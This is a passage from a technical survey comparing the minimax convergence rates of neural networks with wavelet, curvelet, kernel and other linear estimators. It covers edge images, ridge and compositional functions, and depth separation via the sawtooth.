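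Banerjee and Sarkar report a similar failure. They fitted a network with one hidden layer of 16 units to 1,000 noisy samples of a Doppler function, and it smoothed away nearly all the oscillations below x = 0.2. Fitting a separate small network to the five observations nearest each query point reduced the median squared error from 0.023 to 0.003 over 50 data sets.

The network's small size explains part of this difference. The function completes 20 oscillations, so it has about 40 peaks and troughs, while a network with 16 ReLU units has at most 16 kinks. Banerjee and Sarkar say that a network large enough to follow the oscillations would overfit elsewhere. Parhi and Nowak's theory suggests that a wide network with well-tuned weight decay would avoid this, but the comparison does not include such a network.

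Their other objection is that all the network guarantees above bound only the risk averaged over the whole interval. An error of 1 on a stretch of width 1/n adds only 1/n to that average, so a method can reach the optimal rate and still be badly wrong at a particular rough point. Banerjee and Sarkar prove a bound at each point for their local networks, with a rule that chooses the number of neighbours from the data. The bound assumes at most one degree of smoothness near the point and includes a logarithmic factor. Lepski and Spokoiny showed in 1997 that no method that adapts to unknown smoothness at a point can avoid this factor.

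## Images with curved edges: where networks also beat wavelets

Wavelet thresholding has matched the network's rate exponent on the sparse one-dimensional classes so far, whenever the analyst chose a suitable basis, but on images it converges more slowly than the network. A function of one variable can jump only at isolated points, and at each scale only one Haar wavelet straddles each jump. In a photograph, brightness jumps along whole curves, such as the outline of a face, and the number of wavelets that meet a curve doubles at each finer scale.

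The standard example is an image on the unit square that equals 1 on one side of a curve with two bounded derivatives and 0 on the other. Linear estimators have a rate exponent of 1/3 on such images, wavelet thresholding has 1/2, and the best methods have 2/3. Deep networks reach 2/3 up to logarithmic factors, as do two older methods that don't use networks.

### Counting the wavelets that meet an edge

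A two-dimensional wavelet at scale j occupies a square of side 2^(−j), and about 4^j such squares cover the picture. Candès and Donoho point out in *Curvelets* that a curve crosses only about 2^j of them. At scale 10, that is about 1,000 squares out of a million.

Each wavelet at scale j has a height of about 2^j and covers an area of 4^(−j), so its square integrates to about 1. Its coefficient is therefore at most of order 2^(−j), and is typically about that large on squares that the edge crosses. On all other squares the picture is constant and the coefficient is zero. With about 2^j coefficients of size 2^(−j) at each scale, the N-th largest coefficient overall is of order 1/N. This corresponds to a sparsity index of p = 1 for the wavelet series, whereas a one-dimensional step satisfies the sparsity condition for every p > 0. A straight diagonal edge gives the same count as a curved one,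 so the smoothness of the edge does not improve the wavelet approximation.

The exponents 1/3 and 1/2 follow from this count:

- A truncated wavelet series keeps every coefficient down to some scale J. The squares of the omitted coefficients sum to order 2^(−J), and noise in the 4^J estimated ones adds 4^J/n. The two are equal when 2^J = n^(1/3), which gives a risk of order n^(−1/3).
- Thresholding keeps only the roughly √n coefficients above the noise level of about 1/√n. The rate for sparse wavelet series, n^(−(1−p/2)), then gives a risk of order n^(−1/2) at p = 1, up to a logarithm.

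Choosing better thresholds cannot improve the exponent 1/2. Even if we knew in advance which wavelet coefficients exceed the noise, the risk would still be of order n^(−1/2), because too many coefficients exceed it.

No other linear estimator improves on the truncated series either. To see this, place a disc of fixed radius at a random position, wrapping it around the sides of the square if necessary. Candès and Donoho note that the Fourier coefficients of a disc typically shrink like |k|^(−3/2) with the frequency k. The random position makes coefficients at different frequencies uncorrelated, so the calculation for a randomly placed jump carries over, and the best linear rule has a risk of order

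Σₖ min(|k|^(−3), 1/n).

About n^(2/3) frequencies lie below n^(1/3), and each contributes 1/n. The higher frequencies add a term of the same order, so the total is of order n^(−1/3). As in one dimension, cross-validation does not help.

Thresholding the Fourier coefficients also leaves the exponent at 1/3. The large coefficients are nearly all at low frequencies, which a linear method would keep anyway. A nonlinear method therefore improves the rate only if the edge is sparse in the chosen basis.

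### Following the curve

A method that follows the edge needs far fewer pieces. Suppose it replaces the curve with K straight segments. A curve with bounded curvature strays from each segment by at most order K^(−2), so the picture is wrong on a strip with an area of that order. The error on the strip is 1, so the squared error is also of order K^(−2). Estimating K segments adds K/n to the risk, and the two terms are equal at K = n^(1/3), where the risk is n^(−2/3).

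Donoho (1999), in *Wedgelets*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It divides the picture into squares of different sizes and can split a square in two with a straight line. It chooses the division that minimises the squared error plus a penalty for complexity, and can do so quickly. Donoho proved that the method nearly attains the minimax risk for edges with smoothness between 1 and 2, even when the smoothness is unknown.

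Curvelets achieve a similar result with a fixed collection of waves. Each curvelet is shaped like a needle whose width is proportional to the square of its length, and finer scales include more directions. This shape suits a curve with two derivatives, which departs from its tangent by about ℓ² over a length ℓ. At a width of 2^(−10), about 32 needles cover an edge that would meet about 1,000 wavelets. A needle of length ℓ covers an area of order ℓ³, so its coefficient is of order ℓ^(3/2). Since about 1/ℓ needles line up with the edge, the N-th largest coefficient is of order N^(−3/2).

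Candès and Donoho proved that the m largest curvelet terms approximate a picture with curved edges with a squared error of at most order (log m)³/m², compared with 1/m² for ideal adaptive methods. They presented this as a surprise, because many researchers had told them that only a representation adapted to each picture's edges could do so well.

| Method | Squared error with m pieces | Pieces used at n = 1,000,000 | Rate exponent | Risk at n = 1,000,000 |
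|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wavelets down to one scale | m^(−1/2) | 10,000 | 1/3 | 0.01 |
| Largest wavelets only | m^(−1) | 1,000 | 1/2 | 0.001 |
| Largest curvelets, or wedgelets | m^(−2) | 100 | 2/3 | 0.0001 |

The table ignores constants and logarithms. A million samples correspond to a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.

The published noise analysis of curvelets concerns a harder problem, in which the data are noisy integrals of the picture along lines, as in a medical scanner, instead of noisy pixels. In *Recovering Edges in Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*, Candès and Donoho (2000) show that at noise level ε, standard linear methods have a risk of order ε^(1/2), wavelet thresholding has ε^(2/3), and curvelet thresholding comes arbitrarily close to ε^(4/5), which is the best possible exponent. The journal version (Candès and Donoho, 2002) narrows the remaining gap to logarithmic factors.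 With ε² equal to 1/n, the three rates are n^(-1/4), n^(-1/3) and n^(-2/5). The methods rank in the same order as for noisy pixels, but each converges more slowly.

### The network guarantee

Networks also achieve the exponent 2/3, and their guarantee extends to smoother edges and more input variables. Imaizumi and Fukumizu proved the first version for ReLU networks in *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively* (2018). In *Advantage of Deep Neural Networks for Estimating Functions with Singularity on Hypersurfaces* (2020), they extended it to other activations and added explicit lower bounds for competing methods. They say their 2018 paper prompted the comparisons with linear estimators in Suzuki and in Hayakawa and Suzuki.

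The target functions are defined on the unit cube in D ≥ 2 dimensions. A fixed number of surfaces divide the cube into M pieces. Each surface gives one coordinate as a function of the others, and that function has α derivatives. The target function has β derivatives on each piece but may jump between pieces. Neither α nor β has to be a whole number.

The empirical risk minimiser over a suitable class of networks has a risk of at most order

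M · ( n^(−2β/(2β+D)) + n^(−α/(α+D−1)) ) · (log n)².

The first term is the usual error from estimating a smooth function on each piece. The second is the error from locating the boundaries, which have D − 1 dimensions. The same rate appears in Mammen and Tsybakov's 1995 work on estimating sets with smooth boundaries. Imaizumi and Fukumizu also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can improve on the slower of the two terms. For images with α = β = 2, both exponents are 2/3.

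The 2020 paper compares this rate with three lower bounds. The bound for linear estimators adapts an argument from Korostelev and Tsybakov's book *Minimax Theory of Image Reconstruction* (1993).

| Estimator | Largest exponent the bound allows | Value at α = D = 2 | Exponent from counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any linear estimator | α/(2α + D − 1) | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| Truncated wavelet series | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
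| Truncated curvelet series, D = 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first two bounds are correct but loose, and the looseness of the linear bound affects one of the paper's conclusions. The bound proves that networks are faster when α(D − 2β) < 2β(D − 1), which covers every picture with β ≥ 1 but not every case in higher dimensions. With five inputs and β = 1, for example, it requires α to be below 8/3. Imaizumi and Fukumizu say that networks and linear estimators have the same minimax rate in the remaining cases. That does not follow from a lower bound, and it appears to be false. Replacing the random disc with a random ball in D dimensions gives a linear exponent of 1/(D + 1). With five inputs, β = 1 and α = 3, this is 1/6, while the network exponent is 2/7. By the same calculation, networks have the faster rate for all α and β of at least 1.

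The paper does not analyse wavelet thresholding, but counting the cubes that meet a surface gives the method an exponent of 1/D, however smooth the surface is. Networks are therefore faster when α and β are both greater than 1. Their advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs and α = β = 2, the exponents are 1/11 for linear estimators, 1/10 for wavelet thresholding and 2/11 for networks. If every constant is set to one, even a network would need about 100 billion samples to reach a risk of 0.01 in this case.

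### Why curvelets appear both optimal and suboptimal

Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2020) conclude that curvelets are suboptimal in two dimensions for all α and β of at least 2. Candès and Donoho prove that they are nearly optimal for edges with two derivatives. Both results are correct because they concern different estimators. Imaizumi and Fukumizu keep every curvelet down to a chosen scale, so their estimator is linear. It includes curvelets at all positions and in all directions, and nearly all of them contribute only noise. Candès and Donoho threshold the coefficients and keep the few curvelets that line up with the edge.

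For α = 2, networks have no better exponent than curvelet thresholding, but they gain an advantage on smoother edges. With α = 3, the network exponent in two dimensions is 3/4, while curvelets stay at 2/3 because their proportions match a curve's bending but cannot exploit a third derivative. The straight cuts of wedgelets have the same limitation. An analyst could also fit the boundary with curved polynomial pieces, so even here the theory does not show that only a network can attain the best rate. Imaizumi and Fukumizu explicitly limit their claim to an advantage over linear estimators.

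### What the layers do

A network represents a curved edge by composing two simple functions. If the picture equals 1 where x₂ ≥ h(x₁) and 0 elsewhere, the picture is a step function applied to the smooth function x₂ − h(x₁). The early layers compute the smooth function and a later layer applies the step.

For α = 2, two hidden layers are enough. The first layer uses about K units to produce a piecewise linear approximation ĥ of the boundary, and one more to pass on x₂. The second layer receives t = x₂ − ĥ(x₁), and its two units give

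f(x) = (1/w) · [ ρ(t) − ρ(t − w) ].

This is the same steep ramp as for a jump in one dimension, except that it follows the approximate boundary. Ten equal segments approximate the boundary h(x₁) = x₁²/2 to within 0.00125, leaving about 0.0008 of the picture on the wrong side. Twenty segments reduce that area to about 0.0002.

With w = 1/n, the squared error is of order K^(−2) + 1/n. The network has about 4K nonzero weights, so its entropy is of order K·log n. Setting K = n^(1/3) gives a risk of order n^(−2/3)·log n. For a million samples, the network needs only about 100 units, because the two units in the second layer sharpen the edge along its whole length, whereas a wavelet series needs new terms to represent the jump in every square that the edge crosses.

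Imaizumi and Fukumizu describe the result as if the network were approximating a smooth function, which is slightly too favourable. If the boundary is misplaced by δ, the prediction is wrong by 1 on a strip of width δ, so the squared error is of order δ. An error of δ in the value of a smooth function would give a squared error of only δ². The exponent in the convergence rate is therefore 2/3 for an edge with two derivatives, compared with 4/5 for a function of one variable with two derivatives.

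The 2020 theorem covers smooth activations such as the sigmoid as well as the ReLU. A sigmoid network can approximate a step if its weights are large. The construction needs at most six nonzero weights to approximate a step to within any ε, but those weights can grow like ε^(−8). As in the earlier theorems, the guarantee assumes that training finds the global minimum, and there is little reason to expect gradient descent to find it when the weights must be this large.

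These proofs show that depth is sufficient, not that it is necessary. The 2018 paper uses a number of layers that depends on α, β and D but not on the sample size. One of its tables labels that architecture "necessary", although the theorem shows only that it is sufficient. The lower bounds in both papers concern linear estimators, so they leave open whether a nonlinear fit of a network with one hidden layer could reach the same rate. Depth has been proved necessary for other functions, such as a rapidly oscillating sawtooth.

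The 2018 paper's experiment does not settle the matter either. Its target is a function of two variables that changes formula across a line, observed with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Imaizumi and Fukumizu fitted a network with three hidden layers of three units each, starting from 100 random initialisations to reduce the risk of a poor local minimum. They compared it with Gaussian and polynomial kernels and a trigonometric series, all tuned by cross-validation. With 100 repetitions at each sample size from 100 to 1,500, the network had the lowest average error. But the edge is straight, so a single hidden layer can locate it, and the comparison includes neither wavelet thresholding nor curvelets.

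### Learning boundaries from pairs

In *Statistical learnability of smooth boundaries via pairwise binary classification with deep ReLU networks*, Waida and Kanamori (2025) study whether a network can find smooth boundaries without seeing the value of the function at any point. Each data point is a pair of inputs, labelled 1 if the two come from a joint distribution of related pairs and −1 if they are independent draws. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell related inputs from unrelated ones, uses data of this kind.

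The goal is to recover the pieces into which smooth surfaces divide the cube, using the same class of boundaries as the 2020 regression paper. With K input variables, Waida and Kanamori prove a rate exponent of

α / ( (2τ − 1)α + τ(K − 1) ).

The number τ ≥ 1 measures how often the label of a pair is close to a coin toss. At τ = 1, the most favourable case, the exponent is α/(α + K − 1), as it is for boundaries in regression. For two inputs and α = 2, the exponent falls from 2/3 at τ = 1 to 1/4 at τ = 2.

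Pairs cannot determine which region is which, because swapping the names of two regions does not change the distribution of the data. Waida and Kanamori therefore restrict the search to networks near the correct labelling. This restriction depends on the unknown distribution, so an analyst could not run the estimator as stated. They also note that the model does not have to be a deep ReLU network, and that they chose one because earlier results made the conditions of their proof easy to check. Their theorem does not compare networks with linear estimators.

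## Functions that vary in only a few directions

More input variables usually slow learning, but a function of ten variables may change in only one direction, or depend on its inputs through a few simple steps. If its slope is bounded, networks keep the one-variable convergence exponent of 2/3, while linear estimators have the ten-variable exponent of 1/6. This gap exists even when the function has no jumps, kinks or other local features.

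### One unknown direction

The simplest such function is a ridge function,

f(x) = g(w·x),

where w is a direction in d dimensions, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d is the position of x along that direction, and the profile g is a function of one variable. Statisticians call this a single-index model. For example, a patient's risk might depend on ten measurements only through one weighted sum. In what follows, β is the number of bounded derivatives of g, not the tail index of a wavelet series.

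If we knew w, we could replace each input with w·x and estimate a function of one variable. A network with one hidden layer does nearly as well when w is unknown. If all N hidden units share the direction w and differ in their thresholds, the network's output is a piecewise linear approximation of the profile. For β = 1, approximation error and entropy balance as they do with one input, except that each unit has d + 2 weights. Choosing N = n^(1/3) therefore gives a risk of order d·n^(−2/3)·log n. The number of inputs, d, multiplies the risk but does not change the exponent of n. With a million samples and ten inputs, the network needs about 100 units and 1,200 weights. Empirical risk minimisation finds w because it optimises over all weights, but gradient descent may not find it.

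A linear estimator has to work for ridge functions in every direction at once. Each wave cos(2πk·x) is a ridge function because it varies only in the direction of k, so averages of ridge functions in different directions include Fourier series. The convex hull of the ridge functions therefore contains functions that vary in every direction, such as isolated bumps.

The same waves show how much this costs. Take the functions K^(−β)·cos(2πk·x), where k is a vector of whole numbers of length at most K. Up to a constant, each has a profile with β bounded derivatives. There are about K^d of them, and any two that differ by more than the sign of k are orthogonal. Now let the true function be one of these waves, chosen at random and with a random sign. For a linear estimator, this is the problem of a single spike among K^d coefficients, and its risk is at least of order

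min( K^(−2β), K^d/n ).

The estimator either misses the wave or includes noise from every coefficient that might be nonzero. The two error terms are equal at K = n^(1/(2β+d)), where the risk is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)). This is the minimax rate for functions with β derivatives in all d dimensions, so a linear estimator does no better when the function varies in only one direction. With β = 1, d = 10 and a million samples, there are about 100,000 possible waves and the linear risk is about 0.1, compared with 0.0001 for the network, ignoring constants and logarithms.

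### Functions built in stages

Schmidt-Hieber proved a much more general upper bound in 2017, for functions that are compositions of several stages,

f = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀.

Each component of stage i depends on at most tᵢ variables and has βᵢ derivatives. Later stages can magnify an error made at an earlier one. If a later stage has bounded slope, an error of δ stays of order δ, but if it has smoothness ½, the error can grow to order √δ. Schmidt-Hieber therefore defines an effective smoothness βᵢ*, which is βᵢ multiplied by min(βₗ, 1) for every later stage l. The empirical risk minimiser over suitable sparse networks has a risk of at most order

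(log n)³ · maxᵢ n^(−2βᵢ*/(2βᵢ*+tᵢ)).

The slowest stage determines the rate, and the total number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. No method can achieve a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as no component depends on more variables than there were at any earlier stage.

The generalised additive function h(g₁(x₁) + … + g₁₀(x₁₀)), where h and all the gᵢ have bounded slope, can be computed in three stages. The first applies functions of one variable, with exponent 2/3. The second adds ten numbers, which does not slow convergence because addition is infinitely smooth. The third applies h, again with exponent 2/3. The overall exponent is therefore 2/3. If h has smoothness 1/2, the effective smoothness of the first stage is also 1/2 and the overall exponent falls to 1/2.

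Schmidt-Hieber's networks have about log n layers and no weight larger than 1, whereas the constructions for functions with jumps need weights that grow with n. For functions of bounded slope, three hidden layers are enough. The first computes the pieces of each gᵢ, a single unit in the second adds them up, and the third applies h.

He also proved a lower bound on the error of wavelet series estimators for functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h has smoothness α ≤ 1. If h oscillates on the scale 2^(−j), a fixed share of the 2^(jd) wavelets of that size have coefficients of order 2^(−j(2α+d)/2). Because these coefficients are similar in size, thresholding cannot single out a few large ones. The exponent is therefore at most 2α/(2α + d), which is 1/6 for α = 1 and d = 10, even if someone who knows the true coefficients chooses which ones to keep.

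This result comes from a badly chosen basis and does not apply to linear estimators in general, which fail only when the direction is unknown. The direction in Schmidt-Hieber's example is always (1, …, 1), so a linear method can achieve exponent 2/3 by using a kernel that compares inputs only by the sum of their coordinates. On this class, it converges faster than a nonlinear method that uses the wrong coordinates.

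Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, studied Gaussian process regression with any kernel. This method treats the unknown function as a random draw whose covariance is the kernel, and its mean prediction is the kernel ridge estimate. For generalised additive functions of bounded slope, they proved that no mean-zero Gaussian process has a risk exponent above (d + 2)/(2d + 2), which never falls below 1/2. They left open whether the exponent must go to zero as d grows, and said that linear minimax rates for this class were unavailable.

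The random waves with β = 1 are generalised additive functions, up to a constant factor, because k·x is a sum of functions of single coordinates. No linear estimator, including a Gaussian process mean, can therefore have an exponent above 2/(d + 2).

| Method, on generalised additive functions of bounded slope | Exponent | Value at d = 10 | Samples for a risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimiser over sparse networks | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1,000 |
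| Any Gaussian process, bound of Giordano and colleagues | at most (d + 2)/(2d + 2) | 6/11 | 4,600 |
| Wavelet series, any choice of coefficients | at most 2/(d + 2) | 1/6 | 10¹² |
| Any linear estimator, from the random waves | at most 2/(d + 2) | 1/6 | 10¹² |

The sample sizes set every constant to one and ignore logarithms.

Here too, a nonlinear method other than networks can attain the fast rate. *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors* (2021) studies the same kind of composition with stacked Gaussian processes. Giordano and colleagues report that, with careful calibration, these reach the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. They also note that their lower bound does not cover the common practice of learning a few features and then applying an ordinary Gaussian process to them.

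### Different smoothness in different directions

A function may vary in every direction but much more gently in some than in others. Suzuki and Nitanda (2021), in *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness*, describe this with anisotropic Besov spaces, which allow a separate smoothness βⱼ along each coordinate. The rate depends on a single average β̃, defined by

1/β̃ = 1/β₁ + … + 1/β_d.

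To approximate such a function to within δ, we can divide the cube into boxes of length δ^(1/βⱼ) along coordinate j and fit a simple piece on each. This takes about δ^(−1/β̃) boxes. Balancing the squared error δ² against the number of boxes divided by n gives the rate n^(−2β̃/(2β̃+1)). If all ten coordinates have smoothness 1, then β̃ = 1/10 and the rate is n^(−1/6). If one has smoothness 1 and the other nine have smoothness 18, then β̃ = 2/3 and the rate is n^(−4/7).

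A linear estimator can also use long, thin boxes if they line up with the coordinates. Suzuki and Nitanda therefore consider functions h(Ax + b), where h is anisotropic and the matrix A is unknown. The first layer of a network can compute Ax + b, so the network's convergence rate keeps the same exponent, but a fixed basis no longer lines up with the smooth directions. Earlier work avoided slow rates by assuming that the inputs lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface. Suzuki and Nitanda argue that any noise in the inputs breaks this assumption, so they put the condition on the function instead.

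Their proof requires sparse networks. Yang and Fan (2026) removed this requirement in *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions*. They proved the rate n^(−2β̃/(2β̃+1)), up to logarithms, for fully connected networks, where the analyst chooses only the width and depth. They also extended their approximation and learning results to compositions of anisotropic functions. They warn that the constants may grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

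Functions in Yang and Fan's other class have mixed smoothness s, meaning that they have s derivatives in every variable at the same time. The class includes sums and products of functions of single variables. The exponent is 2s/(2s + 1) in every dimension, but the bound has a factor of (log n)^(8s/(2s+1)+4d−4). For s = 2 and d = 10, this factor is about (log n)³⁹. With the constant set to one, the bound then falls below 1 only when n exceeds 10¹¹⁹. Better proofs cannot remove all of these logarithms, because Suzuki's lower bound for the largest of these classes contains (log n)⁹ in the same case.

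Assuming mixed smoothness does not remove the need to find the direction in which a ridge function varies, because such a function has mixed smoothness 1 in ten variables only if its profile has about ten derivatives. When the averaging index is at least 2, a linear estimator that truncates a suitable wavelet series also has the exponent 2s/(2s + 1). Yang and Fan do not prove an advantage over linear estimators in either class; they compare their rates with the minimax rate over all methods.

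### What each benefit is worth

Networks can therefore have two advantages over linear estimators. They can find the direction in which a function varies, and they can adapt to local features along it. The table shows these advantages separately for ridge functions with β = 2 and ten inputs. Here, a profile with kinks is one whose slope has bounded variation.

| Method | Exponent if the direction is known | Exponent if it is unknown, d = 10 |
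|---|---|---|
| Network | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Linear estimator, profile with two bounded derivatives | 4/5 | 2/7 |
| Linear estimator, profile with kinks | 3/4 | at most 3/13 |

Not knowing the direction slows a linear estimator's convergence far more than the kinks do. Schmidt-Hieber's composition theorem covers only the advantage that deep networks gain by learning the direction, because the functions he composes are equally smooth everywhere.

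Suzuki and Nitanda prove a linear lower bound for each situation, assuming uniformly distributed inputs, β̃ > 1/p and p, q ≥ 1, where p is the averaging index of the Besov space and q its third index. When the axes are known, the linear exponent is at most

(2β̃ − v)/(2β̃ + 1 − v), where v = 2/p − 1 for p < 2 and v = 0 otherwise.

For p ≥ 2, this exponent equals the network's, so the bound isolates the advantage of local adaptation, which exists only for p < 2.

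Their second bound covers functions h(Ax + b) with p ≤ 2 and the same smoothness β in every direction h depends on. For a single direction, p = 1, β > 1 and more than two inputs, the exponent for linear estimators is at most (2β + d)/(2β + 2d), up to an arbitrarily small amount, compared with 2β/(2β + 1) for networks. In this case, which combines both advantages, the exponents at β = 2 and d = 10 are 7/12 for linear estimators and 4/5 for networks.

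The true linear exponent is much lower than 7/12. Suzuki and Nitanda use the convex hull, on which nonlinear methods have an exponent above 1/2 in any dimension, so their argument cannot prove that the linear exponent is below 1/2. Using random waves avoids this limit because it amounts to averaging the squares of coefficients, as in the quadratic hull.

The value 3/13 is Parhi and Nowak's linear bound, 3/(d + 3), for functions of bounded variation norm with d = 10 inputs. Apart from linear terms, which a linear estimator can fit with risk of order d/n, their class is the closed convex hull of single ReLU units of bounded size. By the convex-hull theorem, the bound holds even if the true function is just one unit, a·ρ(w·x − b). A network with one hidden unit can fit this function with risk of order d·(log n)/n. With ten inputs, the exponent is therefore 1 for the network and at most 3/13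 for linear estimators. The difference approaches 1 as d grows, whereas it stayed below 1/2 for bounded sparse wavelet series in one dimension.

So one hidden layer is enough to provide both advantages for ridge functions with β ≤ 2. Parhi and Nowak illustrate this with a two-input example, in which they fitted a thin-plate spline, which is a kernel method, and a one-hidden-layer network with weight decay to noisy samples of a triangular wave running in a random direction. The network recovered the wave well, but the spline did not. Both methods did well on a sum of three Gaussian bumps. Parhi and Nowak tuned both methods by hand and compared the results only by eye.

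### Very long inputs

Nishimura and Suzuki (2024), in *Minimax Optimality of Convolutional Neural Networks for Infinite Dimensional Input-Output Problems*, study the search for relevant inputs separately. Their inputs and outputs are infinite sequences, an idealisation of long audio recordings. The function has smoothness aᵢ in input coordinate i, and a coordinate with large aᵢ has only a gentle effect. The i-th output has size at most of order i^(−1/r), with r between 0 and 1. They fit dilated convolutional networks, which apply small filters to entries at widening gaps so that a few layers cover a long sequence. Fully connected layers then process the result.

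The target class is a union over many patterns of smoothness, so the method does not know in advance which coordinates matter. A number c controls how far along the sequence the important ones may lie. In the case of mixed smoothness, with a the lowest value that any aᵢ may take, the exponents are

- (2 − r)·a/(2a + 1) for the networks, up to logarithms;
- at most 2a/(2a + 1 + c) for linear estimators, where 0 < c < 2a − 1.

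For a = 2, r = 1/4 and c = 2, the network's convergence rate has exponent 0.70, while linear estimators have an exponent of at most 0.57. If c is 1/2 instead, the upper bound for linear estimators is 0.73, which does not show that the network is faster. In general, networks are provably faster when c exceeds (2a + 1)·r/(2 − r), which is about 0.71 for these values of a and r.

Each pattern alone gives essentially an ellipsoid, on which nonlinear methods can gain little. The gap therefore comes from learning which coordinates matter, and Nishimura and Suzuki attribute it to feature learning. Their network approximation does not adapt to local features.

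Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have a minimax guarantee that does not assume the function varies in only a few directions. Lai and Sun (2026), in *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with C^{s,λ} Targets*, consider functions with γ derivatives whose input is a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers. If the input contains D numbers in total, the empirical risk minimiser over transformers has the rate n^(−2γ/(2γ+D)), up to a factor of (log n)². With ten tokens of ten numbers each and γ = 2, the rate is n^(−1/26), and a risk of 0.01 would take about 10⁵² samples if every constant were one. Lai and Sun do not compare transformers with linear methods, but good kernel methods reach the same rate on this class, so there would be no gap in the exponent.

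## The sawtooth: a case where depth itself matters

A small network provably needs depth to represent the sawtooth. A network with L hidden layers can produce 2^(L−1) teeth with about 5L weights, whereas a network with one hidden layer needs a unit for every corner. By contrast, one hidden layer was enough to beat every linear estimator on step functions and ridge functions, and for images with curved edges the proofs show only that depth is sufficient.

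### Folding the interval

The building block is the tent map,

τ(x) = 2ρ(x) − 4ρ(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 on the left half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the right half. Applying it L times in a row gives the sawtooth g_L. For L = 3 and x = 0.3, the successive values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so g₃(0.3) = 0.4.

As x moves from 0 to ½, τ(x) rises from 0 to 1, and as x moves on to 1, τ(x) falls back to 0. Composing the existing sawtooth with one more tent map therefore squeezes it into the left half and puts its mirror image on the right. The number of peaks doubles each time, so g_L has 2^(L−1) peaks and 2^L straight pieces. The network has two units in each hidden layer and 5L nonzero weights and thresholds.

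Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, counted the straight pieces in a network's output to show that shallower networks need many more units to match the sawtooth. Adding two piecewise linear functions with a and b pieces gives at most a + b pieces, but composing them can give a·b. A network with l hidden layers of m ReLU units therefore has at most (2m)^l pieces, a bound that grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

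| L | Peaks | Weights in the deep network | Units needed, one hidden layer | Units needed per layer, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 50 | 1,023 | 16 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 100 | 1,048,575 | 512 |
| 40 | 5.5·10¹¹ | 200 | 1.1·10¹² | 524,288 |

The last two columns are lower bounds for an exact copy, and allowing an approximation doesn't lower them much. At the multiples of 1/2^L from 0 to 1, the sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1. A function with t pieces crosses the level ½ at most 2t − 1 times, so it divides these points into at most 2t runs and stays on one side of ½ within each. In any run of three or more points, the function is therefore on the opposite side of ½ from the sawtooth for at least a third of them. The shorter runs contain at most 4t points in total. If t is at most an eighth of 2^L, the function is therefore on the wrong side for at least a sixth of all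 the points.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to average error over the whole interval and to other units. For every k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no network with k layers and 2^k ReLU units can approximate to within an average absolute error of 1/64. Similar bounds hold for convolutional networks that take maxima and for sums of decision trees.

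These functions are extremely steep, since g_L has slopes of ±2^L. Depth can also help with less steep functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* and Telgarsky both cite Eldan and Shamir's *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), which shows that using two hidden layers instead of one can save a number of units exponential in the number of inputs d, for some functions whose steepness grows only polynomially with d.

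### A small class with many peaks

Small deep networks form a small class, so learning the sawtooth does not take an enormous sample, even though it has many teeth. No weight in the construction above exceeds 4, so Hayakawa and Suzuki's entropy bound at δ = 1/n is at most 10L(L + 1)·log(12(L + 1)n). The empirical risk minimiser therefore has a risk of order L²·log(Ln)/n. Telgarsky shows similarly that networks with about k³ layers and parameters can reproduce one particular labelling of some 2^(k³) points, but fail on most random labellings of only about k⁹ points, up to logarithms.

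Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, prove minimax bounds for a whole class of such functions. Each is a composition of L networks with one hidden layer of width at most w. The variation norms of the L parts sum to at most R, and the function stays between −R and R. With noise variance of order R² and a large enough sample, the minimax risk lies between orders

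Lw²R²/n and L²w²R²·log(Lwn)/n.

The lower bound reflects the roughly Lw² adjustable weights, each of which adds an error of order R²/n. The upper bound uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. This dimension is of order L²w², up to a logarithmic factor. For ten layers of width 20, the lower bound is of order 4,000R²/n and the upper bound is of order 40,000R²/n, ignoring the logarithm. Ganguli and Constantinescu conjecture that the lower bound has the right order.

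Each tent map has norm 6, so the sawtooth belongs to this class with w = 2 and R = 6L. The upper bound then becomes order L⁴/n. Two of the four powers of L come from assuming that the noise grows with R. With fixed noise, the entropy bound gives L² instead of L⁴.

The sawtooth counts as simple here because the layers' norms are added together. Nakhleh and Nowak use a norm in which magnification multiplies from layer to layer, and under it the sawtooth has size at least 2^L·(2^L − 1) at every depth. For L = 10 this is about a million, compared with 60 when the layers' norms are added. They point out that the teeth depend on the tent map's slope of 2. If each tent is at most half as high, composing it with itself yields only a single tent. Ordinary weight decay is also a sum over layers, like the norm that Ganguli and Constantinescu use. The squared weights between two successive hidden layers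 of the construction sum to 40, so the total penalty grows only in proportion to L.

### Why the kernel needs so many samples

Ganguli and Constantinescu compare their minimax bound with kernel ridge regression using the NTK of a network of depth D. Their inputs are uniform on a circle, where this kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, so it multiplies each wave of frequency k by a factor of order D²/k². A wave of height 1 and frequency k therefore has a squared norm of order k²/D² in the kernel's function space, and the ridge penalty on it grows as k².

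The factor 1/k² arises because the kernel, as a function of the angle between two inputs, has a kink at zero, and the Fourier coefficients of a function with such a kink shrink like 1/k². Adding layers keeps the kink and changes only the factor D². Tuning λ cancels that change, because multiplying the kernel and λ by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged. In a numerical check on 5,000 grid points, Ganguli and Constantinescu fitted exponents between −1.98 and −1.99 for depths 2, 3, 5 and 10.

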